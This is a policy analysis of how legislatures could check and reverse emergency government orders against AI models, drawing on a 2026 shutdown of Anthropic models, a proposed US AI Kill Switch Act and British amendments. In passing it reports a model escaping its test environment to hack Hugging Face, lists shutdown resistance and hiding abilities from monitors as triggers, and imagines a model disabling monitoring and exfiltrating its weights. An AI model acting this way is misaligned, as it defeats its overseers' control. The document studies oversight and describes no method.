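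Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, replies that law and politics together constrain the executive. In September 2008, when the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to beg House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for congressional action. Huq asks why Paulson would have pleaded if those limits did not matter. He also thinks some statutes have worked, such as the 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance, which he believes effectively controlled government wiretapping until at least 2001.

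Posner and Vermeule accept that Congress can bargain when the executive asks it for new powers. In 2001, Congress limited the authorization for military force to groups connected with the September 11 attacks, and set an expiry date for the Patriot Act's new surveillance powers. They say Congress usually grants most, but not all, of what the executive requests.

Huq's argument is stronger where the executive needs money or new legal authority. An order to take a model offline usually needs neither, so Posner and Vermeule's pessimism about Congress seems more accurate in that case. Their confidence in public opinion is less convincing, because voters can't easily judge a non-public letter based on disputed technical evidence.

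### What the pandemic showed

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, surveyed responses to the Covid-19 pandemic in more than 100 countries to test the idea that nothing restrains the executive in a crisis. For each country, they recorded the legal basis of the response, how much courts and the legislature oversaw it, and whether regional or local governments resisted. They concluded that legislatures had actively overseen the response and in many cases passed new laws for it.

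In a June 2020 draft, Ginsburg and Versteeg reported that 58% of the countries surveyed so far had relied on legislation to respond to the pandemic, while 36% had declared a state of emergency. The first figure doesn't measure how many countries had an active parliament, because governments could rely on existing laws. In England, ministers used a 1984 act to impose a lockdown weeks before Parliament voted on it.

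Overseeing a response is also much easier than reversing it. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) and its research partners tracked whether legislatures in 65 countries sat, oversaw the initial response and continued to oversee it until September 2020. A parliament could do well on all three measures without changing any rules.

Ginsburg and Versteeg expect governments to face weaker checks in a national security crisis than they did during the pandemic. They think checks were stronger during the pandemic because it moved slowly, information was scattered across the country, and national leaders needed local authorities to carry out their policies.

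An order against an AI model looks more like a security crisis on all three counts. It takes effect within hours, a few officials and one company hold most of the evidence, and no local authority has to carry it out. The main difference is that the company can tell its side, as Anthropic did within hours, so legislators may hear a competing account much sooner than they would about a secret terrorist threat.

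Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) are less optimistic in *This time is different?* about what governments did in the pandemic. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency because of Covid-19. Ginsburg and Versteeg's draft gives a smaller share, 36%, perhaps because the two teams used different samples and definitions.

Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index of the emergency powers in national constitutions to explain why some governments declare emergencies more readily than others. One part measures how hard it is to declare an emergency, including whether the legislature must agree and how many grounds the constitution allows. The other measures what the executive gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, censor the media or suspend rights. In earlier work they found that governments declared emergencies more often when the constitution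 made it easier, and they concluded that governments made the same kind of political calculation during the pandemic.

They also found that some governments used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees, and India imposed a strict national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that parliament could not meet, so parliament did not confirm the state of emergency, which the constitution required it to do.

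In an earlier study of natural disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. These countries may differ in other ways that affect the death toll, so the finding doesn't show that the powers themselves caused the extra deaths. But it counts against assuming that an executive with fewer restraints will handle an emergency better.

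### Why few reversals prove little

A legislature's right to reverse emergency orders can prevent some of them without ever being used. Suppose an executive considers ten orders against AI models, and the legislature would cancel four of them. If the executive can predict this, it issues only the other six. If the legislature would instead accept any order, the executive issues all ten. The legislature reverses nothing in either case, but in the first its right to do so prevented four orders.

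Researchers face what they call a selection problem because they see only the orders the executive chose to issue. Huq makes a similar point about legislation. Presidents usually know what Congress will accept and have little reason to ask for a law it will refuse, so a lack of public defeats is weak evidence of who has the power.

Legislators may also leave an order in place because they agree with it. Vermeule (2008) describes a rational legislature as one that updates its view of a risk as the evidence changes and gives the executive power accordingly. Such a legislature would let a justified order stand.

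The table shows what evidence could help distinguish deterrence (the executive holds back because it expects to lose) from deference (legislators accept whatever the executive does).

| Evidence | Suggests deterrence | Suggests deference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal advice and drafts | Officials drop or narrow orders because they expect to lose a vote | Officials pay little attention to the legislature |
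| Timing | Orders often end just before a vote or deadline | Votes and deadlines make no difference |
| Choice of statute | The executive avoids laws with strict review | The executive uses strict and lenient laws alike |
| Effect of stricter rules | The executive issues fewer orders | The number stays the same |
| Legislators' votes | Members demand evidence and sometimes refuse | Members approve orders before seeing the evidence |

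Internal advice would be the most convincing evidence that the threat of reversal deters executives, but governments rarely publish it. Other evidence is partial. President Bush revoked his Hurricane Katrina proclamation just before a House vote, which suggests that the threat influenced him. The Civil Contingencies Act's seven-day deadline gave British ministers a reason to avoid the Act during the pandemic, but they still imposed the lockdown under another law.

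Bjørnskov and Voigt find that governments declare fewer emergencies when declaring one is harder, which also points to deterrence. This evidence is limited, however, because their finding about decrees suggests that a country with few declared emergencies may still take plenty of emergency action.

There is direct evidence that the US termination resolution does not deter presidents. Majorities in both houses voted to end the border and Canada emergencies, and President Trump continued both. A president who expects a veto to stand has little reason to fear such a vote. The Anthropic order can't show whether the threat of reversal deters emergency action on AI, because Congress had no right to reverse the order and so the Commerce Department had no such vote to fear.

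### If AI replaces the officials who might object

O'Keefe argues that Congress will need stronger checks as the government uses more AI, because AI could weaken the restraint that human officials now place on the executive from within. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to obey the law and a fear of prosecution, and a president who wants to abuse power needs many of them to cooperate. Unless the law requires otherwise, the government could replace them with AI systems built to obey every instruction, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole department.

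In South Korea in 2024, reluctant soldiers and police gave the National Assembly time to vote against martial law. An obedient automated force might not have done so. Human officials can also alert legislators to what the executive is doing. If AI systems assessed a model's risks and drafted the order against it, fewer people would be able to warn Congress that the evidence was weak.

O'Keefe proposes requiring congressional approval in advance. Congress would ban the executive from using AI in certain high-risk functions, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. The president could then ask Congress to pass a law allowing a particular system, with conditions on who could use it and for what. Congress would approve some low-risk systems from the start, along with testing and development.

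Under O'Keefe's plan, a divided Congress might block useful systems or lack the knowledge to judge them. He considers these concerns reasonable but thinks automating the executive without more oversight would be disastrous. The plan would make the executive seek a majority before acting, but it would not remove party loyalty. A Congress controlled by the president's party might approve a dangerous system as readily as it now leaves emergencies in place.

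## Which AI emergency actions can a later vote still undo?

A later vote can undo an order that blocks access to an AI model, because the company keeps the model and can switch it back on. A vote can't return computing time the government has already used or customers a company has lost, although the government could pay compensation. If officials have had a model deleted, shared its secrets or launched a cyber operation, a vote can only stop them from going further. US emergency law lets Congress end the power behind an action, but it does not require anyone to restore what existed before.

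### What outlasts the end of an emergency

Section 202 of the National Emergencies Act requires officials to stop using emergency powers once the emergency ends. A saving clause, which protects certain things from a change in the law, limits the effect of ending the emergency.

Suppose a president declares an emergency and uses IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, to bar foreign customers from a model. The company serves one anyway on day 5, officials fine it on day 15, and the emergency ends on day 20. The company can sell to foreigners again from then on, but the saving clause still protects:

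- **Actions taken and proceedings still open.** If officials cancelled a foreign customer's contract on day 2, it stays cancelled. A case they opened on day 10 continues.
- **Cases about earlier conduct.** Prosecutors could bring a new case on day 40 over the sale on day 5, even though the same sale would now be legal.
- **Existing rights, duties and penalties.** The company still owes the fine. This can also help companies, because a government that owed money for computing capacity would still have to pay.

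The act says that emergency powers "shall cease to be exercised" after the end date. That is hard to reconcile with the argument officials might make that the ban itself is an "action taken" and therefore continues. Congress could also cancel the fine by law, but if it did so in a termination resolution, the resolution might lose its fast track, which covers only resolutions to end an emergency.

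Some IEEPA bans can outlast the emergency. The president may continue a ban on transactions involving foreign-owned property if this is necessary "on account of claims involving such country or its nationals", according to LegalFix's *§ 1706. Savings provisions*. This exception suits frozen assets in an unsettled financial dispute much better than it suits access to an AI model. Congress can end a ban continued this way by concurrent resolution, according to PolicyRisk's *§1706 Savings provisions*. Since *Chadha*, however, it would almost certainly need a joint resolution.

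### Sorting actions by what a vote can recover

The table assumes that a vote takes legal effect on the same day. Day 7 matches the British deadline for approving emergency regulations. Day 30 is about the earliest that Congress could send the president a termination resolution if the committees opposed it. Several entries are judgements, because no government has yet taken most of these actions against an AI company.

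| Action | Likely US legal power | When Congress would learn of it | Effect of a vote on day 7 | Effect of a vote on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking access to a hosted model | Export controls, or IEEPA in a declared emergency | Within hours, if the company announces it | Access can return after a lost week | Access can return, but some customers may have left |
| Delaying a release | Export controls, or an informal request | When the company or the press reports it | The release can go ahead sooner | The release can go ahead, but rivals may have caught up |
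| Taking over computing capacity for 30 days | Defense Production Act | Probably when the owner or its customers complain | The owner recovers about three-quarters of the time | The owner recovers none of it |
| Obtaining a company's secrets and sharing them | Defense Production Act | Possibly never, unless the company objects | Officials stop sharing them | Officials stop, but more people may know them |
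| Deleting a model's weights | No clear power; perhaps a condition of a settlement | Probably afterwards | None, unless a copy survives | None, unless a copy survives |
| Launching a cyber operation against an AI system | The president's military powers | Selected committees may learn in confidence | Further attacks stop; the damage remains | Further attacks stop; the damage remains |
| Publishing a model's weights | No clear power; perhaps a leak of a government copy | When the weights appear online | Official distribution stops; other copies remain | Official distribution stops; other copies remain |

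Congress might learn of an action sooner if the president used IEEPA, which has rules on consulting and reporting to Congress (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2000). Those rules would not apply to the other powers in the table.

A hosted model runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet. Blocking access leaves the weights intact, so restoring the service is mostly a technical job. Anthropic took only a day to restore Fable 5 on its own platforms, and customers of the big cloud services regained access soon afterwards.

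Computing time is different because nobody can store it. If the government took 10,000 AI chips for 30 days, it would use 7.2 million chip-hours. A vote on day 7 would return about 5.5 million of them to the owner, and a vote on day 30 would return none. The government would normally pay for what it used, but the payment might not make up for the owner finishing a training run after a rival.

A delayed release also loses value quickly. From 26 June 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available only to about twenty trusted partners. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* reports that the Commerce Department cleared the models on 8 July and OpenAI released them to the public the next day. A vote on day 7 could have brought the public release forward by at most six days. There may also have been no order to cancel, since the German broadcaster DW reported that the government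 had "asked" OpenAI to limit the release.

Nobody can recall a model's weights after strangers have downloaded them. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado concludes that any required safety tests for open-weight models, which anyone can download, should come before publication. For the same reason, she wants the government to show, before it restricts a hosted model, that the model's dangerous ability isn't already available elsewhere.

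### The costs left by the June 2026 shutdown

The order ended after 18 days, but some of its effects lasted longer. The best-documented harm is the sudden loss of service, for which Anthropic apologized to its customers. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the research firm Gartner judged the immediate impact on organizations to be limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Shutting down a model that customers have relied on for months would probably do more harm.

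Replacing an established model can take a long time. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose companies had replaced a model in a working application, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. For 45%, either the new model performed worse and they had to rework the application, or they went back to the old model.

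The survey had no questions about the shutdown, and most of these changes were presumably planned. But it suggests that lifting an order may not bring customers back, because a company that has spent a month moving to another model has little reason to spend as long returning.

Users of Mythos 5 lost time for defensive work. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported that around 50 organizations had access to it for work such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers could use them. Even the first to regain access waited two weeks. The number of flaws that stayed open as a result is unknown.

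Fable 5 was also more restrictive when it returned. Some users complained that it refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic confirmed that its new safeguards would send some routine coding requests to an older, less capable model. A vote to lift the order would not have entitled customers to the original version.

It is much less clear whether Anthropic lost customers in the long run because of the shutdown. In August, *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) used spending data from more than 70,000 US companies to report that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic and that Fable 5 had attracted less business than expected. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests price as another explanation. This uncertainty would make compensation difficult to calculate, since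 Anthropic would have to show which customers left because of the order.

Rivals did report more interest after the shutdown. The Canadian AI company Cohere described "huge" demand, and Augure, a smaller Toronto firm, reported more inquiries, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. Both companies had an interest in advertising this, and the inquiries may not have led to sales.

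Maldonado predicts that careful buyers will now split their work among several suppliers and hesitate to use the best American models in critical operations. That seems plausible, but many had already started to diversify before the shutdown. eWEEK's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* cites a survey in which 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Evidence that the shutdown caused a further shift would have to include a faster rise after June 2026.

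Maldonado also expects the shutdown to help Chinese developers of open-weight models, which no US authority can recall. This is a prediction too, but there is some evidence that the shutdown damaged confidence abroad. According to Computer Weekly, a UK parliamentary committee used the shutdown to illustrate the risk of depending on other countries' technology.

Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again and that this could seriously harm its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list many possible risks in a share prospectus, so the warning is evidence of a continuing risk but not of lost sales. Lifting one order by vote would not remove that risk as long as the underlying power remained.

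### Restoring a model before anyone has fixed it

Undoing an order quickly can also do harm. A vote on day 7 of the June shutdown would have fallen on 19 June, 11 days before the department lifted its controls. Anthropic developed the new safeguard during the shutdown, so a vote that early might have restored the model without it. By Anthropic's account, this would have mattered little because weaker models could do the same things. But if the administration was right about the danger, attackers would have had another chance to use the jailbreak.

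Legislators had little way of knowing whether a fix was coming. On 16 June, a member of the UK House of Lords asked whether Anthropic was dealing with the jailbreak and whether Washington would lift the controls if it did. The minister answered neither question (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), although a British government institute had tested both models before their release.

When Congress ends a national emergency, it can reduce this danger by setting a later end date in the termination resolution, which could allow another week for repairs. The company could also keep the model offline voluntarily, since ending a ban only permits it to restore access. But a company that is losing customers every day has a strong reason not to wait.

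A proposed British amendment would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Before a data centre could resume work, its operator would have had to report what happened and take steps to prevent a recurrence, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but Parliament would not have had a vote on the shutdown.

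Requiring repairs is sensible if the fault is real, but it is hard to judge when a repair is good enough. If the department that issued the order makes that judgment, it could keep a model offline after the legislature has voted to restore it.

### Keeping reversal possible

A legislature that wants its vote to matter has to prevent irreversible steps from happening before it can meet. One way is a preservation duty, which requires officials and companies to keep whatever they would need to reverse an action later. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act contains such a duty.

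For a model, the most important thing to keep is a copy of the weights. Even a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. The company would also need to keep the software and settings that run the model. Investigators would need the records of the suspected fault, because without them legislators might not have the evidence to decide whether to restore the model.

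The main objection to keeping a copy of the model is that someone could steal it. That risk is serious for a model that can help with cyberattacks, but an encrypted copy on a disconnected machine is much harder to steal than one on a working server. A model in storage also can't act on its own. The executive could therefore take a dangerous model offline immediately and wait for a review before deleting it, with little loss of safety in most cases.

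Similar precautions can limit other losses. Before the government takes over a company's chips, it could let the company save its progress on any training run so the work can resume later. Officials who need a company's secrets could limit access to a few named people and ban wider sharing until a review. This would keep the secrets from competitors, although the people who had read them would still know them.

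Preservation can't make a cyber operation or the publication of weights reversible, so any useful check has to come before the action. Congress could require a judge's approval or the agreement of several senior officials. It could also require the executive to consult congressional leaders, although after *Chadha* it could not give them a binding veto. For a cyber operation against an attack already under way, even an hour's delay might be too long. The government would rarely need to publish a model's weights that urgently, so the case for making it wait for a vote is much stronger.

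## What would a workable right to reverse AI emergency orders look like?

A workable right would make each emergency order against an AI model expire after about ten days unless the legislature voted to extend it. It would also stop the executive from imposing the same restriction again under another law. If an order lapsed, officials could still ask a judge to keep a dangerous model offline. The two most detailed shutdown proposals of 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act in the United States and a "last-resort powers" clause in Britain, have no expiry date and give legislators no vote.

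### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) names two incidents that the bill is meant to address. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the other, the Anthropic shutdown, the sponsors say the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

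The U.S. House draft dated 13 July covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions annually, so it could extend the shutdown power to smaller companies without a new law.

To trigger emergency action, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. Covered incidents include the deaths and resistance to shutdown already described, unintended conduct that causes at least $100 million of damage, and a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

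That last category is very broad. An AI agent that gave customers unauthorized refunds might qualify, although the order would have to be proportionate. The Secretary also doesn't have to show that the danger is continuing.

The sponsors' examples fit the trigger less well than the sponsors suggest. OpenAI could argue that its model's escape was part of a test, though the break-in at Hugging Face plainly went beyond the test. In the Anthropic case, researchers had found a jailbreak, but nobody had reported deaths or damage from it. Officials would have had to argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. If that argument failed, the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter, because the bill leaves export-control law unchanged.

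The Secretary's order can require anything from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. If it disobeys, the Secretary can, after a hearing, fine it up to $20 million a day, or up to $360 million over 18 days.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is treated as refused. The order stays in force throughout, so a company could wait a week under it and get no reasons for the refusal. It can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

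The bill requires the Secretary to send Congress a report explaining the incident and the action taken, but sets no deadline for it. An order could therefore last for years without Congress ever voting on it. The bill had not become law by 23 November.

### Britain's last-resort powers

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the British clause, NC12, as an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His 11 co-sponsors included Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent.

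The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres and AI systems. To use this power, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause covers attacks by people using AI as well as by AI acting on its own. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, unless a network had also been compromised.

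Parliament would get the report and debate described earlier, but no vote. The High Court could cancel some measures and order compensation, but the clause expressly provides these remedies only for companies facing enforcement action. A company that obeyed the original order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the Anthropic order. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, cited that order as a warning about relying on foreign technology, according to Hansard. MPs voted down three other amendments but did not vote on NC12. The bill then passed its third reading without a formal count.

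By 21 August, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had tabled a close copy of the proposal in the Lords, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It applied to AI providers as well as data centre operators, and added prison sentences of up to two years. The new penalty paragraph changed the numbering, so the court remedy provision now referred to the wrong paragraph. The error would be easy to correct, but it shows how little attention the check on the power had received.

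Peers called the power a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the criticism that British firms also needed to depend less on foreign technology.

On 11 September the Cabinet Office rejected the proposal, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). A spokesperson argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere (BBC report quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). That is true of an attack from abroad, but the argument is weaker when the danger comes from a faulty AI system that British hospitals or power companies are using.

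On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Peers defeated the government twice that month, over regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers, but neither defeat created a shutdown power. Another major vote on the bill was due on 24 November, according to Martin's *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

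The government did propose an approval deadline elsewhere in the bill. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier that posed a national security risk. A minister could probably use this power to make a power company drop a particular AI model. Regulations would first have to specify who could receive such orders. Urgent regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses approved them. Parliament would vote on the list of possible recipients but not on the orders themselves.

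### How long should an order last without a vote?

If emergency orders expire automatically, the executive must win a legislative majority to extend them, but restrictions on a dangerous model could lapse because the legislature is slow or divided. A shorter initial period makes the executive seek approval sooner but gives the legislature less time to act.

A statute could let the shutdown lapse but still require the company to preserve the model's weights and records for another few months. Keeping a safe model offline costs its company and customers more every day, while storing a copy of its weights costs very little.

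A three-day limit would do the least harm to a company that had done nothing wrong, but legislators might know almost nothing by then. In June 2026, the Anthropic letter became public only on the fourth day. The shutdown ended before a 30-day limit, as in the ARTICLE ONE Act, would have expired.

Britain's seven-day period for emergency regulations fits poorly with the Kill Switch Act, because the Secretary might not answer the company's petition until day 7. A ten-day limit would give Congress three days to consider that answer. That limit would have ended the Anthropic order on 22 June, eight days early, unless Congress had approved an extension.

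Ten days may be too short for a full investigation, since Anthropic's own tests took two weeks. But in the first vote, legislators only have to decide whether the model should stay offline while the tests continue. They could approve a short extension without deciding who was right.

### Who can force a vote, and what happens in a recess?

An expiry date gives the executive a reason to seek a vote, but congressional leaders who opposed an order could then end it by refusing to schedule the vote, even if most members wanted to keep the order.

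The statute could let one-fifth of either house force a vote, which is 87 representatives or 20 senators. If a single member could force one, opponents or supporters might waste time with repeated motions. The statute should also require both houses to vote on the same text. The Senate voted to end the Canada emergency in 2025 and the House did so in February 2026, but they passed separate resolutions, and neither reached the president.

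Recesses are harder to deal with. If only sitting days count, an order issued in August could last for weeks before the deadline, as England's first lockdown did over Easter in 2020. If every day counts, somebody must recall legislators. The US Constitution lets the president recall Congress on "extraordinary occasions", so a president who wanted an extension could bring members back to vote on it.

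If an attack stopped Congress from meeting, a judge could have the power to extend the order by up to seven days, on proof that members could not physically assemble. Giving that power to congressional leaders would be faster, but *Chadha* probably rules it out. The judge would have to refuse if the executive had obstructed Congress itself, as President Yoon obstructed the National Assembly in Seoul.

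### Secret evidence

Officials have good reason to keep some evidence secret, because a detailed description of a jailbreak could help attackers repeat it. But legislators need to see enough of the evidence to judge the order.

In February 2026 a British MP asked whether Parliament could scrutinize cyber security directions even when ministers had to redact them, and the minister answered "Yes". According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), a letter nine days later qualified that answer, saying that Parliament would normally receive copies but that "alternative options for scrutiny could be used" if national security prevented this. That wording lets ministers decide which option to use, and perhaps whether to use one at all.

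Ministers could restrict information further under the government's proposed power over suppliers. They could forbid a company from revealing that it had received an order, and leave sensitive details out of the public notice. The government would publish an annual report, but it would mainly cover the number of orders and the kinds of services affected.

One solution is to brief a small committee. Hansard records a proposed clause that would have sent secret material on foreign cyber threats to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers with access to classified information. A small group is less likely to leak, but other legislators would have to trust its judgement, and its members could not explain their reasons in public.

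If the whole legislature votes, it would be better to let every member read the evidence in a secure room. This would raise the risk of leaks, but officials could remove the exact prompts or code without hiding what the model had done. The executive could also publish a short summary so that the company and outside experts could challenge it.

### Reissued orders and court challenges

An expiry date also needs a ban on reissuing lapsed orders. The British government's amendment expressly allows ministers to remake lapsed regulations. Each new version would need another vote, but it would also start another 28-day period.

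A ban that protected only the exact model named in the order would let officials target the next version for the same reason, while one that protected every later version might make a company immune after one lapse. A better test is whether a new incident has happened since the first order. The drawback is that if officials later discover the original incident was worse than they thought, they would have to persuade Congress or a judge.

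The ban must also cover restrictions issued under other laws. Otherwise, the Commerce Department could reimpose an expired Homeland Security order the next morning through an is-informed letter. Congress would need to leave room for ordinary export controls, such as stopping a sale to a foreign army, which it could do by banning only substantially similar restrictions based on the same incident.

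Congress should write the ten-day limit into the power itself and put the rules for extending orders in a separate section. If a court struck down those rules, orders would still end after ten days and Congress could extend them with an ordinary bill, although a necessary extension might come too late.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

A simple majority may approve an abusive order out of loyalty to the president. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a solution with terrorist attacks in mind.

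Ackerman would let the executive act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would last about two months each and need a majority of 60%, then 70%, then 80% every time after that. Opposition parties would also hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency.

| Stage | Share needed | House votes, if all 435 vote | Senate votes, if all 100 vote |
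|---|---|---|---|
| First extension | More than 50% | 218 | 51 |
| Second extension | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Third extension | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Later extensions | 80% | 348 | 80 |

An emergency with 55% support in each house would pass the first vote and fail the second, so it would last roughly two and a half to three and a half months. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency beyond 21 days, but later extensions need 60%.

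Ackerman's critics disagreed with him for different reasons. David Cole thought he trusted legislators too much and courts too little. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to creating a separate set of constitutional rules for emergencies at all.

Requiring a larger majority for each extension also gives a minority a great deal of power. At the 80% stage, 21 senators could end an emergency that everyone else thought necessary, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. Ackerman wanted extensions to become harder to obtain so that emergency powers would not become permanent. That makes sense for mass detention, but another two months does not make a dangerous AI model safer.

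His timetable is also slow for AI, since the entire Anthropic shutdown would have fit within its first few weeks. Congress also could not easily bind itself to the higher thresholds, because each house can change its own rules by a simple majority.

Congress could get part of the benefit more simply by fast-tracking only the first extension in the Senate. Later extensions would go through the ordinary procedure, in which ending debate usually takes 60 votes. A president would then need some support from the other party to extend an order again, unless that party had fewer than 41 senators.

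### A ten-day limit in practice

The Kill Switch Act's order power could work with an approval deadline under the six rules below. The first five apply the choices above, and the sixth covers restarting a model.

1. An order ends 240 hours after the Secretary issues it, unless Congress has extended it by law. Weekends and recesses count.
2. The Secretary must send every member the order and a summary of the reasons within 24 hours, and make the full evidence available in a secure room. If not, the order ends.
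3. From day 4, one-fifth of either house can force a vote on a joint resolution that extends the order by up to 30 days. The Senate can pass it by a simple majority. Later extensions follow the ordinary procedure.
4. Officials cannot use any law to impose a substantially similar restriction because of the same incident.
5. The company must preserve the weights and records for 90 days after the order ends.
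6. The company must give 72 hours' notice before it restores the model, so that the government can ask a judge to stop it. The company can give this notice while the order is still in force.

The extension goes to the president for signature, so the procedure avoids the problem in *Chadha*. Nothing in these rules delays the original order.

Suppose the Secretary uses this power twice. In the first case, a model has disabled its monitoring system and copied its weights to an outside server. In the second, the administration wants to punish a company for criticizing it, so it falsely claims that the company's model hid its abilities. The votes are invented.

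| Time since the order | Real loss of control | Abusive order |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The company stops the model and preserves its weights | The company stops the model and preserves its weights |
| Hour 24 | Members can read the model's activity records | Members can read a short and mostly speculative report |
| Hour 48 | The company does not contest the order | The company has asked the Secretary to reconsider |
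| Day 4 | Members of both parties force a vote | The president's supporters force a vote |
| Day 7 | The House approves an extension, 390–40 | The Secretary has not replied, which counts as a refusal |
| Day 8 | The Senate approves it, 92–6 | The House rejects an extension, 205–228 |
| Day 9 | The president signs it | The company has already given notice that it will restore the model |
| Day 10 | The order continues | The order lapses and the model can return |
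| Day 25 | Tests show that the fault is fixed, and the Secretary lifts the order | – |

Under the bill as introduced, the abusive order would still be in force on day 10. The company could go to court but would have no date for a ruling, and Congress might not yet have received a report.

The expiry date makes little difference in the first case, because both parties can see the danger. The main problem there is that the order binds the company that made the model, but not a small cloud provider that might be running the copy without knowing it. Officials would need other powers to find and stop the copy. They would also need to learn of the incident quickly, but the bill gives companies 15 days to report one.

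The abusive order would last longer if the president's party controlled Congress and stayed loyal. Suppose the House approved an extension by 220 to 213 and the Senate by 53 to 47. The order would continue until day 40, but a second extension would need 60 Senate votes to end debate, seven more than the president had. Forty days offline could still ruin a small company, and the Senate majority might change its rules to avoid the 60-vote threshold. Even so, the president would have had to win a public vote for the first extension and could not count on winning another.

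### Could a lapse restart a dangerous system?

Yes, if Congress failed to act in time and the company switched the model back on before fixing it.

Supporters of automatic expiry can reply that Congress would rarely let a plainly dangerous model return, but even a small failure rate could matter. Suppose the executive issues 100 orders, of which 80 are justified. If Congress fails to extend ten of the 20 unjustified orders and two of the justified ones, two dangerous models will return along with ten safe ones.

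On these invented numbers, the deadline is worthwhile only if restarting a dangerous model does less than five times as much harm as keeping a safe one offline. That may be true for a model that writes insecure code, but it almost certainly isn't for one that can attack hospitals.

The 72-hour notice and the judge are meant to deal with the worst cases. If judges blocked nine in ten dangerous restarts but also two of the ten safe ones, the procedure would free eight safe models for every 0.2 dangerous ones, raising the break-even point from five to 40. That is a large improvement, but it still might not be enough for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

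A federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, so this step need not leave a gap. The government should have to show that restoring the model would probably cause serious harm, using evidence the company or a security-cleared lawyer can challenge. The Kill Switch Act lets the Attorney General sue over violations of its rules, but restoring a model after an order lapses would not be a violation, so Congress would have to add a separate right to sue.

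Judges often defer to the executive on national security, so an administration that lost the vote in Congress might get the same shutdown from a court. To limit this risk, the law could cap the first court order at 14 days. A longer order would require a full hearing, at which the judge would have to decide independently whether the model was dangerous.
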